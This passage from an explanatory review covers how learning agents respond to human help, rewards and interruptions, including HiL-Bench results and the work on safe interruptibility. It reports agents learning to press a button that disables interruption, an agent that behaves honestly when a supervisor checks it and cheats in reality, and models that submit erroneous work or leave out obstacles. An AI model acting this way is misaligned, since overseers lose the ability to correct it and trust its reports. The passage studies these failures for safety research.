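where ε is a small extra penalty. This is the return for staying stuck forever, even though a reset will soon follow. If rewards are never below 0, ε is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, getting stuck is worth −10 however good the fresh start turns out to be. The critic therefore doesn't credit the mistake with the rescue, as it might have done with the jammed peg.

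Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Irreversible mistake | Resets | Labels from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | Falling into a trench | Scheduled every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug to a target | Dropping it outside a marked area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at changing speeds (Half-Cheetah) | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

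On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed about one reset every 25,000 steps, and its requests leveled off as training went on. An earlier method that asks for a reset whenever the robot fails to return to its starting position needed far more. Another method, which couldn't ask for resets, received only 10 and made no meaningful progress. On Half-Cheetah, PAINT needed about as many resets as a method that had a label for each of 3 million steps.

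The threshold of 0.5 does not depend on the penalty for a reset, so it is right only if rescuing a stuck robot is worth exactly twice that penalty. If a rescue is worth 9 and the penalty is 1, the agent should ask for help as soon as the chance of being stuck exceeds one in nine.

PAINT can also ask for help too late. Xie and colleagues warn that if the agent first reaches irreversible states late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones and greatly delay the agent's next request.

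### A price per intervention or a fixed budget

A designer can limit help by penalizing each intervention or by capping the number of interventions. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods with the roles reversed. Its learning agent is a copilot that can override a human pilot, and each override takes some control away from the person. The copilot played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Programs with humanlike faults simulated the human pilots, including one that had an 80% chance of repeating its previous action.

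With a per-override penalty, the copilot lost a fixed amount of reward each time it overrode the pilot. With a budget, it could see how many overrides it had left in the episode. Once it had used them all, the pilot's actions went through unchanged, and the copilot was penalized for trying to override them.

Penalizing each override worked better than setting a budget for them. With the penalty, the copilot came close to the best possible score on *Super Mario Bros.* while overriding 21% of the pilot's actions. With the budget, it did about as well as an earlier method for three of the four Lunar Lander pilots. It did very badly with the fourth, which kept repeating its actions, because those flights lasted much longer and used up the budget. A penalty lets the amount of help grow with the length and difficulty of the task, but a budget guarantees a limit, which may matter more to a person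 with little time to spare.

The right penalty depends on the size of the other rewards, so Tan and colleagues also tried a penalty that adjusts automatically to reach a target override rate, much like the one in EGPO. The copilot still overrode often, even with targets of 0 to 20%. They conclude that this version can't serve a user who wants very few interventions.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, put a fixed price on help for language models. In their system, ReHAC, one model decides before each step whether a second model or a person should take it. The first model's reward is

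task score − λ × number of steps the person takes from then on,

where λ is 0.06, 0.08 or 0.1 and a perfect score is 1. At λ = 0.08, three human steps cost 0.24, so they pay only if they raise the score by more than that.

Feng and colleagues tested ReHAC with real people on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. As the penalty λ for using human help rose, people took a smaller share of the steps and performance fell. At the lowest penalty, ReHAC used about 30% more human help than a model prompted to decide when to ask, and at the highest it used about 20% less. It earned more reward in both cases.

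In further tests at λ = 0.08, GPT-4 stood in for the person. It took 51% of the steps on HotpotQA but only 4% on a database-query task. The reported rewards imply about 1.9 helper steps per HotpotQA question and 0.24 per database task. Handing over half the steps isn't necessarily over-asking, because λ was the same for both tasks and the helper's steps were presumably worth much more on HotpotQA.

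### Tasks with missing information

A model can't weigh the downsides of asking for help if it doesn't notice that it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. They took tasks that leading models could usually solve and had experts introduce three to five gaps into each.

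- In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. For example, a task may ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
- In 36%, a request has several reasonable meanings, such as which countries count as the Middle East.
- In 22%, instructions conflict. One task asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The model must not be able to guess the answer or find it in the files, and one answer must not reveal another. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

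Many gaps become visible only after work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The model asks questions through a tool called ask_human. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles them instead of a human, comparing each question with a list of the gaps and sample ways of asking about them. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question can resolve only one gap, so the model can't ask for everything at once.

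In a check against human judgments, the second model missed 9% of the relevant questions. Trinh and colleagues added more sample phrasings to the tasks with the most misses.

### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two fractions. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

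Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The result is close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. Suppose a task has three gaps, and we compare Ask-F1 with a reward of 1 for every question.

| Behavior | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Reward of 1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 questions, of which 3 resolve all the gaps | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 3 questions, each resolving a gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
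| 1 question, resolving a gap | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No questions | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ask-F1 favors the agent that asks the three necessary questions over the one that asks the person 12. A reward for every question would reverse that ranking, and would favor an agent that asked 100 even more.

But Ask-F1 also ranks the agent that asked one question above the agent that asked 12, although only the second agent has all the information it needs to finish the task. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much the nine wasted questions burden the person and how valuable the finished task is, and Ask-F1 includes neither.

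### What the models did

The table shows results for four models in the original experiments. A model succeeded if it solved the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% |
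| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% |

The two GPT models asked far too few questions. SQL tasks had four gaps on average, and GPT-5.3 Codex asked roughly one question per task. The burden of asking can't explain this, because a question used only one step and every answer was essential. By the condition above, the model must have overestimated its chance of succeeding alone. This fits the recorded attempts, in which Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models mostly worked confidently from wrong assumptions.

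Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and submitted its work anyway. In one category of SQL failures, where the model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted work despite clear evidence of error in 9 of 20 cases when it had no one to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it could ask.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many questions on SQL tasks, wasting about four of its 6.6 questions per task. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HiL-Bench* (2026), a summary of the research, attributes this to questions that were too vague to get the right information. Claude Opus 4.6 was even less precise on software tasks.

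Trinh and colleagues also give precision and recall for several other models, so we can estimate the number of questions each asked as gaps × recall / precision. For Gemini on SQL, this gives 3.99 × 0.592 / 0.356 = 6.6 questions per task, which matches the reported figure. The same formula gives about ten questions per task for GLM-5.1, which had 55% recall and 21% precision on SQL, and roughly eight of those were wasted.

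This is over-asking, but it isn't evidence that training had rewarded the models for asking questions. Trinh and colleagues did not examine how training had rewarded asking. The models also left many gaps unresolved, so they seem to have been poor at identifying what they needed to know.

Later models do better. GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps across both types of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and both models had a precision of 53%. GPT-5.5 therefore asked about twice as many questions without wasting a larger share of them.

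By December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. These scores aren't directly comparable with the success rates in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks. The leaderboard gives only one number per model, so we can't tell whether the newer models ask better questions or just more of them.

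OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can continue with other work while it waits, which makes asking less disruptive. If no reply comes, the model may proceed on sensible assumptions, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions.

Other reports describe agents that carried on when they should have stopped or spoken up. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. These agents acted without involving the overseer, or left out information the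 overseer needed, rather than provoking interventions.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, to ask better questions. They found Ask-F1 itself hard to train on because it gives only one score at the end of a task. They used this reward instead:

- +0.3 for each question that targets a gap,
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered,
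- at the end, the share of gaps the model asked about.

In the example with three gaps, asking the three necessary questions earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Asking 12 questions earns 0.9 − 0.9 + 1 = 1, and asking a single good question earns 0.3 + 0.33 = 0.63. Asking too many questions still earns less than asking only the necessary ones, but it now earns more than asking too few, whereas under Ask-F1 it scores lower.

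The reward also encourages speculative questions. If three gaps remain, a question that hits one adds 0.63 to the reward and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 14%. That may suit a model that rarely asks, but a busy person might want a larger penalty for misses.

Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions on 120 tasks of each type and tested them on 30 others. *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, shows these results:

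| Type of task | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Precision and recall both rose, so the higher scores did not come from asking for help indiscriminately. The model also improved on the type of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. Ask-F1 reached 30% on SQL after training on software, and 12% on software after training on SQL. The gains in task success are less certain, because with 30 test tasks they amount to solving about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks.

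The reward didn't include task success, so the model learned to ask without being directly rewarded for using the answers. Trinh and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty for irrelevant questions, which would have shown whether that penalty prevented a flood of questions.

The model couldn't earn more reward by creating new gaps, because the experts had fixed the list of gaps in advance. Most real work has no such list, so someone would have to judge whether each question was necessary. If the judge accepted any question that sounded reasonable, the model could again earn more reward by asking as many as possible.

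## Human trainers who reward the cycle of error and correction

Trinh and colleagues set their rewards for questions in advance, so they could ensure that asking 12 questions earned less than asking the three necessary ones. A person who trains an agent by praising and scolding it decides on the rewards while the agent is learning. Making a mistake and correcting it can then earn more in total than making no mistake. For example, a dog that gets a treat whenever it returns to the path can earn more treats by leaving the path first.

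### The garden path

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people give feedback with this flaw. Participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. After each move, they chose a response on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1.

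A loop of six moves (up, up, right, down, down, left) takes the dog along the path, through the garden and back to its start. If the feedback around the loop sums to more than zero, the loop is a positive reward cycle, and a learner that treats feedback as reward can gain that net reward on every lap.

Suppose the trainer gives +0.5 for each move on or back onto the path and −0.5 for each of the two moves in the garden. Each lap then has four rewarded moves and two penalized ones, for a total of +1. If the house is four rewarded moves away and the discount factor is 0.9, walking straight home is worth 1.72 and circling forever is worth 2.04, so circling is better for the learner. With a discount factor of 0.8, walking home is better, because it is worth 1.48 and circling is worth 1.25.

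The trainer could add a prize for reaching the house, but how large it must be depends on how much the learner values later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 0.45 is enough. At 0.99, it would have to be more than 15, about 31 times the reward for ordinary praise.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each responded to 24 dogs. Each dog made a single move, and together the dogs covered every possible move on the grid. The researchers added up each person's responses to the six moves of the loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

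Seventeen of the participants generally praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any move that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. Their feedback is even easier to exploit, because a dog can earn praise by walking back and forth on the path. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a learner that maximizes reward.

Most participants thought that dogs take future rewards into account, as 92% said a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Yet they apparently didn't expect the dog to try to accumulate their praise.

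In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog seemed to improve for five days, walked straight to the house on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. Of the 37 people, 24 gave that lap positive feedback, and the average feedback was +0.67. The surplus was smaller than in the first experiment, and Ho and colleagues note that some people had been reducing their praise as the dog improved.

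The dogs in both experiments followed a script, so the study shows that people give exploitable feedback, not that an agent exploited it. Participants also saw at most one cycle of error and correction. A learner would need many cycles to benefit, and a person watching the third or fourth might well stop rewarding it.

A programmed reward never stops in this way. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle that was rewarded for progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward over and over. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which treating human feedback as reward also often produced positive reward cycles and unintended behavior.

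### Making gains and losses cancel

A designer can remove the surplus by rewarding progress and charging the same amount for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 3 along the path and is −1 in the garden. The table shows the reward for each move around the loop. The last column gives each reward's value at the start of the lap, using a discount factor of 0.9.

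| Move | Change in potential | Reward, no discounting | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 to 1 | +1 | +0.900 |
| Up | 1 to 2 | +1 | +0.720 |
| Right | 2 to 3 | +1 | +0.567 |
| Down, into the garden | 3 to −1 | −4 | −2.843 |
| Down | −1 to −1 | 0 | +0.066 |
| Left, back to the start | −1 to 0 | +1 | +0.590 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

The dog still earns a reward for coming back to the path, but it has already lost four times as much by leaving. The total is zero because the formula adds each state's potential when the dog enters that state and subtracts it when the dog exits.

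Ng and colleagues prove that adding rewards derived from a potential never changes which behavior is best. They also prove that any other added reward can change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best behavior unchanged. They trace several well-known bugs in earlier reward schemes to rewards that did not come from a potential.

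Because these rewards cancel in the same way, they don't give the dog a lasting reason to go home. If the walk ends at the house and the house has a potential of zero, the last move earns a reward of -3 and the walk home also totals zero. The designer has to add a separate reward for reaching the house, and the potential only helps the dog discover it sooner. A potential of 4 for the house would act as a bonus for ending the walk there. This would be harmless here, but it could distort the agent's choice if episodes could end in several ways.

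The formula suits a programmer better than a human trainer. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, four praises of +0.5 add up to 2, so the trainer could cancel them only by giving −1, an electric shock, for each of the two moves in the garden.

### Treating feedback as a comment

Designers can change how the agent uses the trainer's feedback instead of correcting the feedback itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that people use praise to tell a learner that its last action was right, and expect it to want to act correctly. A learner that treats feedback this way has no incentive to repeat a cycle of error and correction for its net reward. It avoids the garden because the trainer scolds it there, regardless of how much praise comes later.

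In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learns to predict the trainer's response to each action and chooses the action with the best predicted response. It doesn't consider the feedback that later actions might bring, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. This removes the incentive to go in circles to collect more praise, but it can't supply information that the trainer leaves out. If the trainer praises every move on the path equally, a TAMER agent has no reason to prefer the moves that lead to the goal.

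TAMER also assumes that an action always deserves the same response. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, the scripted dog behaved as described. In the third, every participant saw it take the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the forbidden cells.

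People praised the first step of that detour when it improved on the dog's previous behavior and scolded it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to +50, their average response was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

This resembles a quantity called the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

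Suppose crossing the forbidden cells is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The detour then has an advantage of about +3 for a dog that nearly always crosses the forbidden cells, but about −3 for a dog that nearly always takes the best route. For the second dog, the best route itself has an advantage of about zero. A trainer whose feedback follows this pattern gradually stops praising good behavior as it becomes routine. TAMER can wrongly treat the fading praise as a sign that the behavior has become worse, and MacGlashan and colleagues report an example in which a robot unlearned behavior for this reason.

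Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. After each action it changes the numbers θ that determine the agent's policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate, f the feedback, π(s, a) the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding makes it less likely. COACH has no critic, so bootstrapping can't pass the praise for returning to the path back to the decision to leave it. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

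Real feedback doesn't match the advantage that closely. When a dog already behaves perfectly, no action has a positive advantage, so the feedback for a lap through the garden should total less than zero. Ho and colleagues' participants watched two perfect days before their dog walked this lap, and they rated its ability accurately, yet their feedback averaged +0.67.

The real-time version of COACH could also bring some of the problem back. People give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, while the robot in MacGlashan and colleagues' demonstration makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. The algorithm therefore applies feedback to actions from a few steps earlier and uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, to spread it over even earlier ones.

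Suppose the dog enters the garden and gets two scoldings of −0.5 each, then returns to the path and gets four praises of +0.5 each. If the trace fades by half at each step, the total credit for entering the garden is −0.52. If it fades by only a tenth, the total is +0.44, and the algorithm makes entering the garden more likely. COACH lets the trainer choose among traces of different lengths, so a careful trainer can avoid this by choosing a short one.

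### An agent programmed to misbehave when ignored

Human trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, so the agent has less to learn from. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tried to get more feedback by making the agent perform worse whenever its trainer was less attentive. In the study, 79 students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good placements of a piece and another for bad ones.

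The agent calculated how often the trainer had recently responded, giving each step five times the weight of the one before. If a trainer who had responded to every piece missed one, this frequency fell from 1 to 0.2. The agent then drew its next move from five candidates, ranging from the placement it rated best to the one it rated worst. It was generally more likely to choose a bad placement when the frequency was lower.

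The researchers compared this agent with one that always chose its top-rated placement. In a third group, the agents misbehaved according to a different trainer's feedback, so the researchers could separate the effect of misbehaving when ignored from the effect of misbehaving in general.

Across all the trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups, and the agents that always chose their top-rated placement learned to play better. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, since a deliberate mistake doesn't stand out when the agent plays badly. These trainers gave feedback most often to agents that misbehaved when ignored and least often to agents that never misbehaved deliberately.

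That comparison involved groups of 10 and 16 trainers, and the difference was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p < 0.1). Selecting trainers by their results also weakens the benefit of random assignment. The evidence is too weak to support Knox and colleagues' claim that they established the first causal link between misbehavior and a teacher's attention.

The paper suggests two reasons why the misbehaving agents learned less. Bad placements may have taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help them find the best move. The trainers may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

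Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the experiment as showing that such an agent can draw more feedback but performs worse. However, the two findings come from different sets of trainers. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' own earlier experiments, people gave more feedback when the agent told them how its performance compared with that of agents trained by others, and the agents that did this ended up performing better.

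The agent did not learn to provoke its trainers. Knox and colleagues wrote the rule that made it misbehave, and it earned no reward for the amount of feedback it received. A TAMER agent following only its own learning rule would not choose a bad placement now to get more attention later, because it considers only the trainer's immediate response.

A learning agent could discover the same tactic if it treated feedback as reward and valued future feedback enough. In these experiments people gave more praise than punishment overall, so extra attention might increase the agent's reward, unless most of it was punishment for the misbehavior. Knox and colleagues don't report how much of the extra feedback was praise and how much was punishment. People do seem to commonly change how they teach in response to mistakes. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) found that people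 taught differently depending on whether a robot made errors, both when they chose from fixed options and when they could teach more freely.

### Tantrums, time-outs and asking directly

Behavior analysts, who study how consequences affect how often a behavior occurs, have long dealt with the same problem in children. Adults often respond to misbehavior with a time-out, briefly removing the child from attention and activities. This discourages the misbehavior only if the child would rather have stayed.

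*Some Determinants of the Reinforcing and Punishing Effects of Timeout* (Solnick, Rincover and Peterson, 1977) describes a six-year-old girl with autism whose tantrums became more frequent when time-outs followed them. The time-outs let her engage in repetitive self-stimulating behavior, which she apparently found more rewarding than the session they interrupted. In a second experiment, with a 16-year-old boy, time-outs worked when the researchers made his ordinary surroundings more rewarding, but not when those surroundings offered little.

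The two cases match the two sides of the condition for provoking an intervention. A designer can make what follows an intervention less attractive or improve the ordinary situation. For an artificial agent, the latter could mean teaching it the task better before relying on penalties.

Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, kept the reward for problem behavior available but gave children another way to get it. They first found that problems such as aggression, tantrums and self-injury were most likely when children lacked adult attention or faced tasks that were too difficult. They then taught four children with developmental disabilities to ask adults for attention, help or both. The problem behavior decreased in all four.

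Carr and Durand's explanation for this is that the misbehavior and the request served the same purpose, so strengthening one should weaken the other. A child who misbehaves to escape a difficult task gains little from learning to ask for praise. Similarly, an artificial learner's help request has to bring the same assistance as the mistake. If a robot jams a peg because a person will then insert it, a button that only returns the arm to its starting position is a poor substitute.

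The comparison is limited, partly because these experiments involved very few children. An adult who stops responding to a child's tantrums may be ignoring a real need for help, whereas the designer of an artificial agent can often remove the reward for a mistake without depriving the agent of anything it needs. But the designer can't count on the agent to take a scolding as a sign that it did something wrong, as a child may. An agent that maximizes reward treats the scolding as a penalty to weigh against the praise that follows.

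## Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

A designer can choose a learning rule that keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, instead of correcting the rewards. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions, however frequent, don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best with no further interruptions. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

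Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, only to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go outside, the outdoor job is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

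Interruptions can also make the outdoor job look too good. Suppose the weather is dry, but the way out crosses an icy ramp. The robot is still trying random moves, so it slips half the time and earns nothing when it does. The outdoor job is again worth 0.5, and for now the robot does better to sort. If an operator takes the controls on the ramp and always gets the robot across, the outdoor job is worth 1, and the robot heads for the ramp because someone will help it there.

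Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins with how the operator intervenes. Instead of picking the robot up, the operator makes it walk indoors using its own motors. The robot then follows a mixture of two policies:

executed policy(a|s) = θI(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the one the operator imposes. I(s) is between 0 and 1 and is high in states that call for an interruption, for instance when someone has pressed a button. θ is also between 0 and 1, and limits how reliably the robot obeys.

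### One interrupted step under two rules

Q-learning and Sarsa both update the rating of an action after seeing its reward r and the new state s′:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, next action taken)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Inside the warehouse, the robot rates going out at 4 and sorting at 3.9, so it goes out, which earns no immediate reward. Outside, it rates carrying a box at 5 and turning back at 2. Rain starts, and the operator makes the robot turn back.

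| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Next action used in the update | Carrying a box, rated 5 | Turning back, rated 2 |
| Target for going out | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| New rating for going out | 4.05 | 3.78 |
| Next choice | Going out | Sorting |

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest action rating in the new state. Forcing the robot to turn back doesn't change that rating, so it doesn't affect the update. Sarsa instead uses the rating of the action the robot takes next, so it learns from the operator's choice.

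The same difference appears on the icy ramp. Suppose the robot rates a safe step at 5 and a slip at 2. Without an operator, Sarsa's targets average 3.15, which is less than the value of sorting. With an operator who always forces the safe step, every target is 4.5, so Sarsa learns to go out. Q-learning's target is 4.5 with or without the operator.

The ramp loses this extra appeal as the robot improves. A forced action can't be worth more than the best action available, so once the robot always takes the safe step, the operator adds nothing. But an agent still has a reason to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward, and Orseau and Armstrong use this to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.5, one job gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and is worth 1.8. Another gives 1 at every step and is worth 2, but it takes the agent through a state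 where an operator can force a step with no reward. If that happens at least half the time, the second job is worth at most 1.75, and an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the first.

Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change. It draws an action from the agent's own policy in the new state and uses that action's rating in the target, even if the operator forces a different action. In the rain, the robot would usually choose to carry a box, so the target is usually 4.5. On the ramp, the targets average 3.15 with or without an operator, which correctly reflects how often this robot still slips.

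### How often an operator can interrupt

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its share of random actions shrinks to zero. An operator who always interrupted in the same state would prevent the agent from trying its other actions there, so it would never find out what they do.

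Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes disobey. One schedule that works is

share of random actions = 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n,

where n is the number of visits to the state. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that exploration never stops altogether.

The agent obeys 90% of interruptions after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. The lower early rate is a drawback for an emergency stop, which people may need most while the agent is inexperienced. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether obedience could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

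They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. They leave open whether every algorithm can be fixed as simply as Sarsa, including policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

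### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two neural-network agents in the environment where a button disables the interruption. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so it loses many points if the interruption holds it in place until the end of a 100-step episode. After a million training steps, A2C, an on-policy method, had learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, had not.

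Rainbow's success depended on how the researchers set it up. They had to change its code so that it updated the action the interruption forced (up) instead of the one the agent proposed (left). They also turned off Rainbow's standard multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several actual steps before bootstrapping. These steps can include forced ones, so multi-step returns make the algorithm partly on-policy.

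The test gives agents a reason to avoid interruption but no reason to seek it. Rainbow passed, but only the theory suggests that it would also pass a test that gave it a reason to seek interruption.

### Which algorithms take overrides into account

Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to any rule for changing an agent's actions. They add a function P_A(a|π, s) to the usual description of an environment, which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its own policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states.

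In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 or 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

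| Algorithm | Overrides it takes into account | What it learned to do | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Choose reality and try to cheat | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa's rule) | None | Choose reality and try to cheat | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa (the ordinary rule) | Those at later steps | Choose the simulation and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | All | Behave honestly in the simulation, then cheat in reality | 3 |

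Each algorithm learned the same behavior in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies test whole policies and select those that earn the most reward, so the override's effect on reward influences which policies they select. They found a policy that passes the supervisor's check and then cheats, and would presumably exploit a profitable override just as readily.

Whether a learning algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether they enter the quantity it optimizes. Knowing whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy isn't enough, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

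Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite earning the least, because they cheat openly and the supervisor catches them. But ignoring interference with their actions can also be harmful. In another gridworld, drinking whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the gold. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the only ones that avoided it were algorithms that disabled the switch.

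*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent. Designers don't always want agents to ignore interruptions either. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that should finish or secure its work before someone turns it off at 2 a.m. every night. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent never bring about its own shutdown, since shutdown may be desirable if the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe.

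### When the override becomes part of the environment

Whether Q-learning is immune to interruptions depends on which action the data record. Suppose the robot on the ramp proposes stepping off the edge, but the operator walks it across and parks it beside a full pallet, in a state worth 10. If the data record the forced steps, Q-learning learns the value of those steps and can take them itself. If the data record only that the robot stepped off the edge and arrived beside the pallet, Q-learning assigns stepping off a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for a safe step.

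The maximum in the Q-learning formula doesn't help, because the rescue now appears only as part of the reward and the next state. The agent will therefore learn to provoke it.

Designers can choose what the agent ignores by choosing which actions the training data records. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the data recorded each move the agent intended instead of the random one it made. This works only if the change to the agent's action depends on what the policy does in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor in their main experiment, who checks what the policy would do in a simulation.

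Even with the right records, the proofs cover only agents that store a separate rating for each action in each state and have tried them all. The driving agents that headed for the edge of the road did not meet these conditions.

### A simulated world during the interruption

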